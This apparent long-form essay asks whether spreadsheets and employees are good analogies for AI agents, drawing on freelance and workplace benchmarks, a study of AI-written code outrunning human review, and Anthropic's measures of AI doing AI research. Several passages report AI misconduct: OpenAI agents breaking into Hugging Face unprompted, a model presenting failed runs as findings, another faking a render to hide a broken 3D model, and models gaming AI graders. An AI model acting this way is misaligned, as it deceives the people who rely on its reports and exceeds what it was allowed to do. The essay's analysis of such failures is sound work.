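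Dan Davies, who has written about AI as a sceptic, has friends who have become enthusiastic about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He now finds it hard to doubt that people will spend money and change how they work to use such tools, but he worries that Claude Code could become a "super-Excel". A large bank does not want an employee tracking its risks in a private spreadsheet, but until now the trouble this could cause has been limited, because an employee whose spreadsheet became too big to manage had to call the IT department. With an agent, the same employee can keep building. The IT department then has hundreds of homemade programs to secure and connect, and the company could end up slower overall, because the extra output has to wait for the people who were already the bottleneck.

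In the September 2026 essay *AI, tools and transformation*, Evans points out that a company could have given everyone a PC and Lotus 1-2-3 in 1983 without changing how it processed invoices. Most people are good at their own work and do not spend time imagining tools for it. Even someone with a good idea for handling invoices cannot impose it on other departments, because a change that affects hundreds of people requires a decision, a purchase and perhaps 18 months of selling.

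Evans describes a range from improvised tools to institutional ones. A small firm that hires five graduates a year manages with email and a shared spreadsheet, while the accounting firm PwC hires three or four thousand and uses dedicated software. Tasks move in both directions. A consultant once told Evans that half his jobs were moving clients from Excel to a database, and the other half were moving them back. Evans expects AI to change the point at which a task moves, so that a small firm might keep its shared spreadsheet for longer, but he doesn't expect AI to stop tasks from moving. He also thinks the most important uses of each new technology were ones nobody had imagined beforehand, so he is wary of detailed predictions in either direction.

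### Does AI have the same properties?

These expectations depend on a few facts about what spreadsheets were and how people used them. If one of those facts isn't true of AI, the expectation based on it has less support.

Spreadsheets had many uses, but they automated only the arithmetic. Goldstein found doctors using them for anaesthetic calculations and a casino using them to place slot machines. In each case, a person had to find the numbers, choose the formulas and decide what the answer meant. AI agents in 2026 can attempt all of these steps, though their reliability varies a great deal from step to step. Evans notes that a user can ask a model to build a tool or simply to do the task.

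A spreadsheet also did nothing until someone typed into it. A writer at ArnoldIT made this objection to Harford in 2024, arguing that spreadsheet fever spread among people, while AI does its work largely without them. That was an exaggeration when most people used AI by typing questions into a chatbot, but it fits agents better. A person still gives an agent its task, but the agent then chooses its own steps, sometimes for hours. Nobody had told the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face to do so, whereas a bad spreadsheet formula could mislead a bank only if someone typed it and someone acted on the result.

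The third property is that a spreadsheet's abilities stayed the same until the next version came out. This is partly true of AI, since a model does not learn a job by doing it, as Karpathy complains. But an agent that lacks a tool can often write one, and new versions can follow within months. Lotus took more than three years to overtake VisiCalc, and it did the same thing better. An accountant who learned to advise clients in 1983 therefore did not have to wonder whether next year's spreadsheet could advise them too.

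The comparison with accountants depends most on people having other work to move into. Sneider stopped adding up columns and began helping clients think about hiring, prices and loans, which VisiCalc could not do by itself. People still have such work now. METR found models poor at designing new tests, and Narayanan expects the work between tasks to stay with people. But nobody knows how long this will last. People take years to train for a new kind of work, while the length of the tasks that models can finish has been doubling every few months. Demand for analysis could grow enormously, as Evans expects, without creating jobs for analysts, if AI does the extra work.

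Finally, spreadsheets played almost no part in making better spreadsheets. Lotus used them to forecast sales of 1-2-3, but the program contributed nothing to its own next version beyond this kind of office help. AI already writes code and runs experiments for the companies that build it, and some OpenAI staff credit it with ideas too. This difference matters most to people who expect rapid change, and the history of accountancy offers no guidance on it.

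### One report, three ways

Suppose an analyst reports every month on sales and costs at a dozen branches. The hours below show how much of the analyst's and the manager's time each version of the report takes. They are invented, except for the speed of the arithmetic, which follows Jackson's 80-fold gain.

| Step | By hand | With a spreadsheet | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting figures from the branches | 8 | 8 | 1 |
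| Calculating | 16 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Finding out why the figures changed | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Writing the report | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Checking and approval | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total hours | 40 | 24.2 | 8 |

The spreadsheet makes the calculating 80 times as fast but the whole report only about 1.7 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast spreadsheet would leave 24 hours of work. This is the stalled gain Davies has in mind, and it happens because the spreadsheet does only one of the five steps.

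The agent works on every step. It requests the missing figures, does the calculations, searches branch emails for an explanation of a bad month and drafts the text. Human time falls to eight hours, a third of the 24 the report takes with a spreadsheet. But most of the saving depends on how long checking and approval take. If the manager requires the analyst to trace every figure and explanation back to its source, and that takes 20 hours, the total returns to 24.

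AI agents may need more checking than spreadsheets. A spreadsheet formula does the same calculation every month, and anyone can click on the cell to read it. An agent may give a plausible but wrong explanation for a fall in sales, and use a different method next time. It can catch wrong sums by comparing its totals with the branches' records, but it is harder to verify that a branch lost customers to road works without telephoning someone who works there.

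The difference grows after the first report. The analyst with a spreadsheet has 16 spare hours, which the manager soon fills by asking what would happen if the company closed two branches or raised prices by 3%. The analyst's job becomes more interesting, as Sneider's did. A manager with an agent can ask it those questions directly and get the answers the same evening.

Managers have gone around their analysts before. In the early 1980s the finance chief of the Connecticut Mutual Life Insurance Company could not get information from his own experts, so he took an Apple and a copy of VisiCalc home for the weekend and worked it out himself. A colleague told Levy that the experts came to learn VisiCalc the following week. Learning it made them useful again, because someone had to build the spreadsheets. An AI agent needs much less operating, so learning to use one helps analysts less, although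 an analyst who knows the branches will still notice wrong answers that a manager would miss.

An agent could also produce the report every night without being asked, and the company could let a second agent order stock based on it. The analyst might then see the figures only after the company had acted on them. With a spreadsheet, someone would have had to set up the automatic ordering deliberately, and would probably have noticed that it no longer involved a person.

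### The best defence of the comparison

Defenders can reply that AI is not the first tool to help build its successors. Engineers design computer chips with software that runs on the previous generation of chips. Programmers routinely use a compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions a processor can carry out, to build a better version of that compiler. Computing improved in this way for decades while people stayed in charge.

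This is a good reason not to treat every case of AI helping to build AI as the start of a runaway process, but a weaker reason to expect the old pattern to continue. A compiler translates programs without deciding how compilers should work. AI agents now make some of the decisions about how AI should work, though only a small share so far. We can't learn from spreadsheets or compilers whether progress would accelerate if that share grew.

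The second defence is that people still do the checking. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a passage whose hero is "Brenda", who stands for the employee in every finance department who really understands its spreadsheets. Her manager used to send a report back to her when he wanted a change. Now he asks the AI in Excel, which gets it wrong. The joke supports the defenders' claim that organisations need Brenda, but it also shows how easily a company can stop using her without anyone deciding to.

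The history of spreadsheets is much better evidence that checking is needed than that it will happen. JP Morgan had every reason to check its risk formula and still missed an error in it. Many skilled checkers also learned to spot wrong figures by producing figures themselves, and fewer people may learn this way if AI does that work. Davies asks whether AI can correct its own mistakes at a reasonable cost. If it can, the defence is much weaker. Otherwise, companies will have to pay people to correct the mistakes or live with them.

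### Which conclusions follow

Evans's argument about organisations holds up best, because it depends little on how the tool works. Companies still have regulators, departments that disagree, and employees who have no time to redesign their own jobs. A more capable agent shortens the technical part of reorganising work but leaves most of the negotiation. The exception is a new firm built around agents, because it has no old departments to persuade. Evans mentions law firms of this kind and wonders whether they will matter more than a "PC-enabled" law firm did in the 1980s.

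Harford's warning about errors applies even more strongly to AI, because an agent can act on a mistake as well as calculate one. His point about tasks fits any technology that automates part of a job, as AI still does in most jobs. But it offers little guidance on a system that could take over the remaining tasks faster than people could move to new ones.

The spreadsheet's history does not show that AI will create more jobs in the occupations it enters. Accountancy grew quickly before the spreadsheet and more slowly afterwards, and it is only one of many possible comparisons. The same Census Bureau tables show that the number of telephone operators fell by a quarter in the 1970s, from 408,560 to 306,360, as the telephone system became more automatic. Evans himself warns against forecasts that would have missed what happened to accountants, taxi drivers or journalists. Journalists' work changed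 little when the internet arrived, but their newspapers lost the classified advertising that paid for it. Forecasts based on taxi drivers or telephone operators will be much bleaker than those based on accountants, though the evidence for each is equally real.

The fact that spreadsheets remained tools also doesn't mean that AI must. Nor do the differences between them prove that AI will become more than a tool. Agents that take on whole jobs could still be too unreliable or too expensive for most firms to use, and even if AI helps to build AI, each round of improvement may be harder than the last. But a system that accepts a goal, chooses its own steps and works unsupervised has started to resemble an employee, which is why many people now make that comparison.

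## Comparing AI to an employee

The best-known version of this comparison is in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He predicted that by about 2027 companies would be able to hire a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that would go through onboarding like a new employee, message its colleagues, use the company's software and work for weeks to complete a project.

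Most software helps a company only after people have worked out how to fit it into their jobs, but companies already know how to hire. Aschenbrenner reasoned that if AI could join a company like a new employee, the company could skip much of the reorganising, and the economic effects might come in a sudden jump. That would bypass adaptation, the slow last stage in Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how technology spreads.

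### From remote worker to research intern

Altman had already imagined everyone having a personal team of virtual experts. In a post at the start of 2025, he wrote that during that year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and change how much companies produce. The same month, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, told an audience at Davos that the chief executives there would be the last to manage only humans.

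Axios' *The AI personification trap* objected that an agent is no more a worker than a typewriter or a copying machine, and pointed out that software companies have a commercial reason to call it one. They usually charge customers for each employee who uses a product, so AI that lets customers employ fewer people cuts their income. If they sell "AI workers" that cost less than human ones, they can raise their prices and still save customers money.

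By 2026 OpenAI was using a job title, "automated research intern", as a research milestone, and it says it has now built one. The title is modest, since interns need supervision, but it still encourages people to think of the system as they would a human employee. They picture one agent filling one job under a manager, much as a person would, and they expect it to learn by doing the job and to answer for its work.

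### Why 2025 disappointed

Altman's date was wrong. A year later, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work, explained why in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become very good at programming jobs with many steps, and according to Newport, the industry assumed that this skill would carry over to other work. No equivalent of Claude Code appeared for other occupations. OpenAI's general-purpose ChatGPT Agent once spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

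Marcus told Newport that language models would never deliver on the industry's promises, because companies were building "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". Karpathy said this would be the decade of the agent, not the year of the agent. Newport concluded that nobody knew how to build the promised digital employees.

Newport's account of 2025 holds up well, and programming came first partly because code is easy to check. But that left open whether other kinds of work would follow, and in 2026 some began to.

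### Agents on whole paid jobs

Most tests of AI use short exercises, but *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on complete freelance projects, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI run the test.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 projects, selected from those collected from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project comes with the client's brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the finished work. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share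 of projects that pass.

When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects, or six of 240. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8% in July 2026. On the 10 November leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%, or about 99 projects, and the next best model passed 21.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

Some of the improvement came from better conditions. The first agents could spend at most $30 on each project. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the testers allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave the agents up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. They also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the work or the money ran out. The scores therefore overstate how much the models alone improved,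 though the combined result is the relevant one for anyone deciding whether to hire a freelancer.

A fair comparison between an agent and a freelancer also has to include the cost of the agent's failures. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 cap on every project, each accepted piece of work would have cost about $950, 50% more than the $633 average that freelancers charged. The real figure was lower because most projects cost less than the cap.

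Agents do best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and finding data. They struggle when many files must be consistent, such as in a 3D model of a house that must be correct from every side. They also often fail at programming projects, despite the success of coding agents elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as the human working time rose, so the length of a job is a poor predictor of whether an agent can do it. Current models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet cannot reliably transcribe music. An employer who has seen someone complete a difficult week-long project will usually trust them with an hour's work in the same office, but cannot safely assume the same of an agent.

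The organisers say that the best score is doubling every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The past rate is about right, but a score of 41% can double only once more. The test also leaves out physical work, long-running projects and work that requires talking to the client, so a score of 41% doesn't mean AI can do 41% of remote work.

### An employee's work is harder to package

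A freelance project is easier to hand over than a job, because the client has already written the brief and gathered the files. Two tests from autumn 2026 more closely resemble an employee's work.

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and marked the results against the standards it sets for employees (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this was still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision.

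The mistakes often came from poor judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those blanks as an important finding about what the models could do. A human intern might also have set the limit too low. Most supervisors would worry much more about presenting the blanks as a finding, because a reader of the finished report might not notice the mistake.

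In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's employee standard, including the two that lead its own index of AI capability. But Epoch had already dropped one task from the exercise, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that task.

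The research firm SemiAnalysis built the GDPx test from 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and cybersecurity. In one task, the agent joins a simulated private equity deal and has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files, as a junior associate would. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* says that when the test launched on 2 November, the best model completed only 12% of the tasks, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity and biology, so the results partly reflect what companies allow their models to do. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place but is weak at software engineering.

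The gap between 41% on freelance projects and 12% here probably has several causes, likely including difficulty finding the right information. Judging by OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, inconsistency seems to be another. In a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5% correctly on all five attempts and got the rest wrong at least once, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A manager would not keep an analyst who might answer more than a third of questions differently on another day, however good the best answers were.

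An AI with a perfect score on such tests would still leave much of a job undone. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick writes that he thinks Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

### Twice the output, and who checked it

The fullest evidence on what happens when a company adopts AI on a large scale comes from software. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a developer submits for review, and it is merged when it becomes part of the product.

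In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tracked 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026, using 196,212 pull requests. Because the company didn't limit what developers could spend on AI tools and much of its code was new, the researchers treat their results as close to the best a company could expect.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Merged requests per engineer rose 2.31 times. All requests submitted by active developers, merged or not, rose 2.09 times.

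| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests a month for each active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share that the company labelled as written by AI | Near zero | About 90% |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that an automated reviewer checked | About 19% | About 84% |

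Some of this rise might have happened without AI. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using the tools, and estimated other changes at the company from developers whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, until it had roughly doubled after nine months. Their cautious estimate, which removes company-wide changes in each month, is a gain of 46% at the level of use in April 2026.

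The size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers' simplest model gives an average effect of 42%, but two methods designed for staff who adopt a tool at different times give about 14% and 18%, and neither of those results is statistically significant. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the more productive ones may simply have used it more.

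The pieces of work grew larger, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split them up. Requests for new features rose 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, so the extra work wasn't mainly routine. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how valuable the new code was to customers.

Review turned out to be the limit. The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting. The company gave most of the extra checking to software rather than doubling its number of reviewers, which would have kept each reviewer's load at its old level.

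Code quality showed no sign of a sudden fall. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same or fell slightly. But the reversal rate doesn't capture security flaws, or code that works now but becomes hard to change later. Because people are reading less of the code, the company is also less likely to find such problems early.

Other organisations show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 of them, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so it may come from a few very active people. The clearest drop was among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators". The share of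 their work that people reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to less than 30%.

Aschenbrenner expected AI workers to spare companies from reorganising, but this company had to change how it checked code, even though it was eager to use AI and paid for as much as its developers could use. Its agents were less capable than the worker he described, and better ones might need less checking. Until they do, comparing agents to new hires will mislead companies about what to plan for. A new engineer writes code but soon starts reviewing other people's too, so the team can check more code as it produces more. Agents can also review code, but relying on them for both jobs is like having new hires approve one another's work.

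### Learning the job and answering for it

Employees become more useful as they learn how a company works, an ability Karpathy thinks models lack. Giving an agent examples doesn't always make up for this. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style for graphics, but the model still produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer made a simple one.

At the company He and colleagues studied, the developers may have done most of the learning, since the gains grew as each one used the tools more. But the models were improving over the same months, and the researchers could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models. When they tested whether output jumped with new model releases, a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

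AI also helped much less with old code. Output rose by 44% in codebases the company had created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. An old codebase contains years of decisions that nobody wrote down, and a long-serving engineer may remember the reasons for them. But the newer code also used more modern technology, so AI's lack of institutional memory is only one possible explanation for the gap.

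An agent cannot be responsible for its work in the way an employee is. It has no wages, licence or reputation to lose, and no court can hold it liable. One of the freelance projects required a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture made from it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have thought the job was done. A freelancer caught doing this could lose the client.

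On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant, and that "mission creep" is common. OpenAI's agents went much further when they broke into Hugging Face.

Axios lists as one attraction of AI workers for company leaders that they won't raise ethical concerns or question management's decisions. This is also a loss for the company, because auditors, nurses and engineers sometimes prevent disasters by refusing to sign something. If agents do the work, someone else has to be in a position to refuse and know enough about the work to see when they should.

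He and his colleagues recommend that companies plan review as carefully as production, decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a person reading them, and keep track of code that nobody now reads. A reviewer who approves twice as many changes without comment is still formally responsible for them. A company wouldn't need to settle these questions about review for each piece of a trusted colleague's work, so if it thinks of its agents as colleagues, it can easily leave them unanswered.

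### What no employee can do

In other ways the comparison makes AI seem less powerful than it is, because a company can copy a good model but not a good engineer. A manager can start a thousand agents one day and shut them all down the next, without hiring or dismissing anyone.

An AI "workforce" can also improve all at once. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% on the freelance projects, and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. A customer who switched to Fable 5.2 got the improvement immediately, without training or hiring anyone.

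Prices can change just as abruptly. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It also says Astra beat Fable 5.2 on the same test at about 5% of the cost, though OpenAI ran Fable at the most expensive setting. Salaries don't fall by two thirds in a few months, so a business plan that treats an agent as a cheap employee could be out of date before the company carries it out.

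Copying a model also copies its mistakes. Two accountants can catch each other's errors partly because they have different habits and training. Two copies of a model are likely to share a blind spot, which will also affect every company that uses the model. This is one reason to be cautious about the automated reviewers that replaced people in He and colleagues' study, especially when the same model both writes and reviews the code.

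AI graders already have a related weakness. The Center for AI Safety built one to judge the freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older AI models. For the two newest models, it estimated success rates of about 18% and 19%, while people had found 6% and 8%. To catch the bathroom picture, for example, a grader had to open and inspect the 3D file, and AI agents are still bad at using that kind of software.

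### Headcount and supervision

Companies are already comparing AI to employees when they make staffing decisions. The chief executive of Shopify, the online shopping company, said teams must show that AI cannot do a job before they ask to hire someone for it. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

Shopify's rule makes managers think before they hire, but it treats the choice as one between a person and an agent. The tests suggest that agents can do some of the tasks in almost any office job, but all of the tasks in very few. A manager who decides that AI can do a job still has to find someone to do the remaining tasks and check the agent's work. This usually falls to colleagues who already have a full workload, and it won't appear in the headcount plan.

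The comparison also affects who gets hired. An "AI intern" takes the simple tasks that companies used to give junior staff, but it will not become a senior colleague who supervises the next intern. This may not matter to the company if later models can do senior work, but otherwise it will be short of experienced people some years after it stopped training them.

### Tools that collaborate, and automation without autonomy

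In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika divide tools into those that automate a task and those that extend an expert's abilities. An automatic gearbox works even if the driver knows nothing about gears, while a stethoscope is useless to someone with no medical training. AI can be either kind of tool, but its designers and users have to choose one for each task.

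They argue that a tool designed to automate a task is often a bad collaborator when it falls short. In one study, radiologists used an AI tool that was more accurate than two thirds of them, yet on average it did not improve their diagnoses. The radiologists often overruled its confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones. The tool gave no reasons for its predictions, so they could not tell when to trust it.

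Cockpits contain both kinds of tool. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had little recent practice at flying by hand and faced many confusing warnings. They lost control of a plane that could still fly, and it crashed. A head-up display, which projects flight information onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, leaves the pilot flying throughout. Airlines have found that landings with these displays damage fewer tails and tyres than automatic landings.

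Autor and Manyika say designers should build tools that keep human experts involved wherever those experts still have to be ready to step in. Silent approval of AI-written code does not do this. The reviewer is supposed to be the last safeguard, but the process gives them little reason to understand the code.

Their forecast looks less secure than their rule. In August 2025 they wrote that AI would probably not be ready to automate expert work fully for most of the next decade, and they compared imperfect automation to jumping halfway across a canyon. AI's best score on freelance projects has since risen from 2.5% to 41.3%, and a client who needs a logo has no use for a tool that still requires a designer. But the comparison still fits much of this work, because clients don't know in advance which four projects in ten will succeed. They have to check all ten, which takes an expert if the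 project is a building plan.

In *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, makes a distinction that bears on whether "employee" is the right word for AI. In automation, software carries out tasks that people have defined or shown by example, while in autonomy, an artificial mind sets its own goals and adapts to situations nobody planned for. A third kind, assistance, uses the same technology to help people think and decide, and he believes AI's real potential lies there. He wrote the essay when driverless taxis were just starting to carry passengers, and said that AI then had no autonomy at all.

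His claim about adapting has held up poorly, because at least one model has since handled a task that its designers are unlikely to have planned for. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with lights into a games console. As far as he knew, there were no public instructions for reprogramming the keyboard. The model read the code of the two apps that controlled it, worked out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games, all on the first try.

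The claim about goals is more convincing. Mollick chose the goal, and the model had no stake in whether the games were good. Employees have lives outside work and their own reasons for wanting to keep their jobs. Management depends on this more than managers usually notice, because promotion, trust and the threat of dismissal work on people who care what happens to them. But an agent without goals of its own can still do things nobody wanted if it pursues its assigned goal in unexpected ways. Companies therefore need to control agents' access to things such as files, payments and the internet, rather than rely on the loyalty they would expect from staff.

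### What a comparison can establish

Arguments over whether AI is "really" a tool or a worker are seldom productive, and research on metaphors helps explain why. The Institute for Law & AI's review *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a weapon, an adviser, the new electricity, a labour enhancer and a labour substitute. Its central point is that metaphors can be more or less strained, and more or less suitable for a particular purpose, but not strictly wrong.

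Metaphors influence what people build and which problems they notice. Soviet philosophers in the 1950s rejected the comparison between people and machines, so Soviet researchers came to treat computers as "tools to think with" and put less effort into machines that think, which American agencies were funding. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the software a collage tool that stores compressed copies of other people's pictures. Defenders compared it to an inspector who measures every artwork and keeps no copy. Copyright law might treat the software very differently depending on which description a court accepts.

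The effect has limits. In a 2011 study, some people read a description of crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Most people in both groups favoured law and order, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which put more weight on measures like those used in public health. So the employee comparison probably pushes executives to think in terms of posts and salaries without determining what they decide.

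Comparing AI to an employee can suggest what to test, but it cannot supply the result. The comparison prompted the useful question of whether agents could complete a freelancer's project, and evaluators answered it by opening the files for each project. The comparison also cannot show how AI will develop. Calling a system an "intern" does not make it likely to become a senior researcher, although people naturally expect interns to progress.

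Comparing AI agents to employees leads people to overestimate their reliability, including their sense of what the job is for, and to underestimate their scale and speed. These two errors do not cancel out. A supervisor can manage one unreliable recruit, because they soon learn which tasks to keep away from that person. Thousands of copies of that recruit, working through the night, can produce more than anyone has time to read. They are also replaced by a different model every few months, and what the supervisor learned about the last model may not apply to the next.

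## How much AI research does AI already do?

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. But a count of agents doesn't show how much of the research they do. Companies' direct estimates of that share range from about a quarter to more than 80%, largely because they measure different things.

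### Four measures and a worked example

People often confuse four measures of how much AI contributes to AI research. The share of code is the proportion of a company's new code that AI writes. The share of tasks is the proportion of research tasks, such as finding out why a training run crashed, that AI completes. Researchers' speed is how much people get done with AI compared with what they would get done without it. The speed of AI progress is how fast a company's models are improving compared with before. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on the speed of AI progress, but the share of code is by far the easiest to measure.

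The measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 10 on writing code and 30 on choosing experiments, reading results, talking to colleagues and getting jobs to run on the company's computers. Then AI starts writing 80% of the code. The researcher writes the rest in two hours and spends three more instructing the AI and correcting its work, so the same work takes 35 hours, which makes the researcher about 1.14 times as fast. The AI finishes two of the week's 20 tasks without help.

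AI progress speeds up by much less than 14%, because experiments need computing power and faster researchers do not bring the company any more chips. Suppose that when researchers work 10% faster, the company's software improves about 4% faster. A gain of 14% then speeds up software progress by a little over 5%. Companies also make progress by buying more and cheaper computing power, and on the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate, software accounts for about 45% of the total. AI progress as a whole therefore speeds up by about 2.5%, so one year is enough for progress that used to take a year and nine days.

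| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | 0% | 80% |
| Share of tasks that AI finishes alone | 0% | 10% |
| Researcher's speed | 1 | 1.14 |
| Speed of software progress | 1 | 1.05 |
| Speed of AI progress | 1 | 1.025 |

Even if AI wrote all the code instantly and perfectly, the other 30 hours would remain, and the researcher would be only a third faster. Speeding up one step can't save more time than that step took, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. In this example, AI helps only with code, which was roughly true in 2024 but is no longer true at the leading companies.

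### Who writes the code

The best-known figure for AI's share of code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines it can trace to Claude, and its tracing has gaps. Ordinary programs generated some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have publicly put Claude's share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code that never reach the finished product.

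Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the engineer would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand each day as they merged in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to write more by hand now than they did then, so Claude's true share is probably closer to the leaders' figure.

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that if engineers' other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could increase the amount of code only by a limited amount. If that other work took half of an engineer's time, for instance, output could at most double. By this reasoning, an eightfold rise means that the other work has become faster too, or that engineers now produce code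 they would not have bothered with before.

Some of the work AI does for researchers is probably work they would otherwise have left undone. Anthropic describes staff building exploratory tools and clearing up problems they had put off for years. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they did not put Anthropic's research four years ahead, because nobody had thought the errors worth four years of an engineer's time. A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive. He argued that AI lets people easily produce a lot of code of very low value.

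The extra code also needs checking. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer adds something.

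### Research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, includes an index of the share of tasks that AI does. The index uses six levels of automation devised by Epoch AI. At AL0, AI takes no part. At AL3 ("collaborates"), it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and release a solution with no human involved.

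In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and worked at AL3 or above on more than 90%. It did not reach AL5 in any of the work the company measured.

Sources give different early figures for the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude leads. Mint and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* put it under 1% in February 2026. Chan and colleagues put it at 1% in March, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes it as effectively nothing at the start of the year. These figures are consistent if the share was below 1% in February and reached 1% in March, in which case nearly all of the increase came in five months.

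According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. A judge that is slightly too quick to say a person "supervised" the work rather than "directed" it could move a lot of work from AL3 to AL4.

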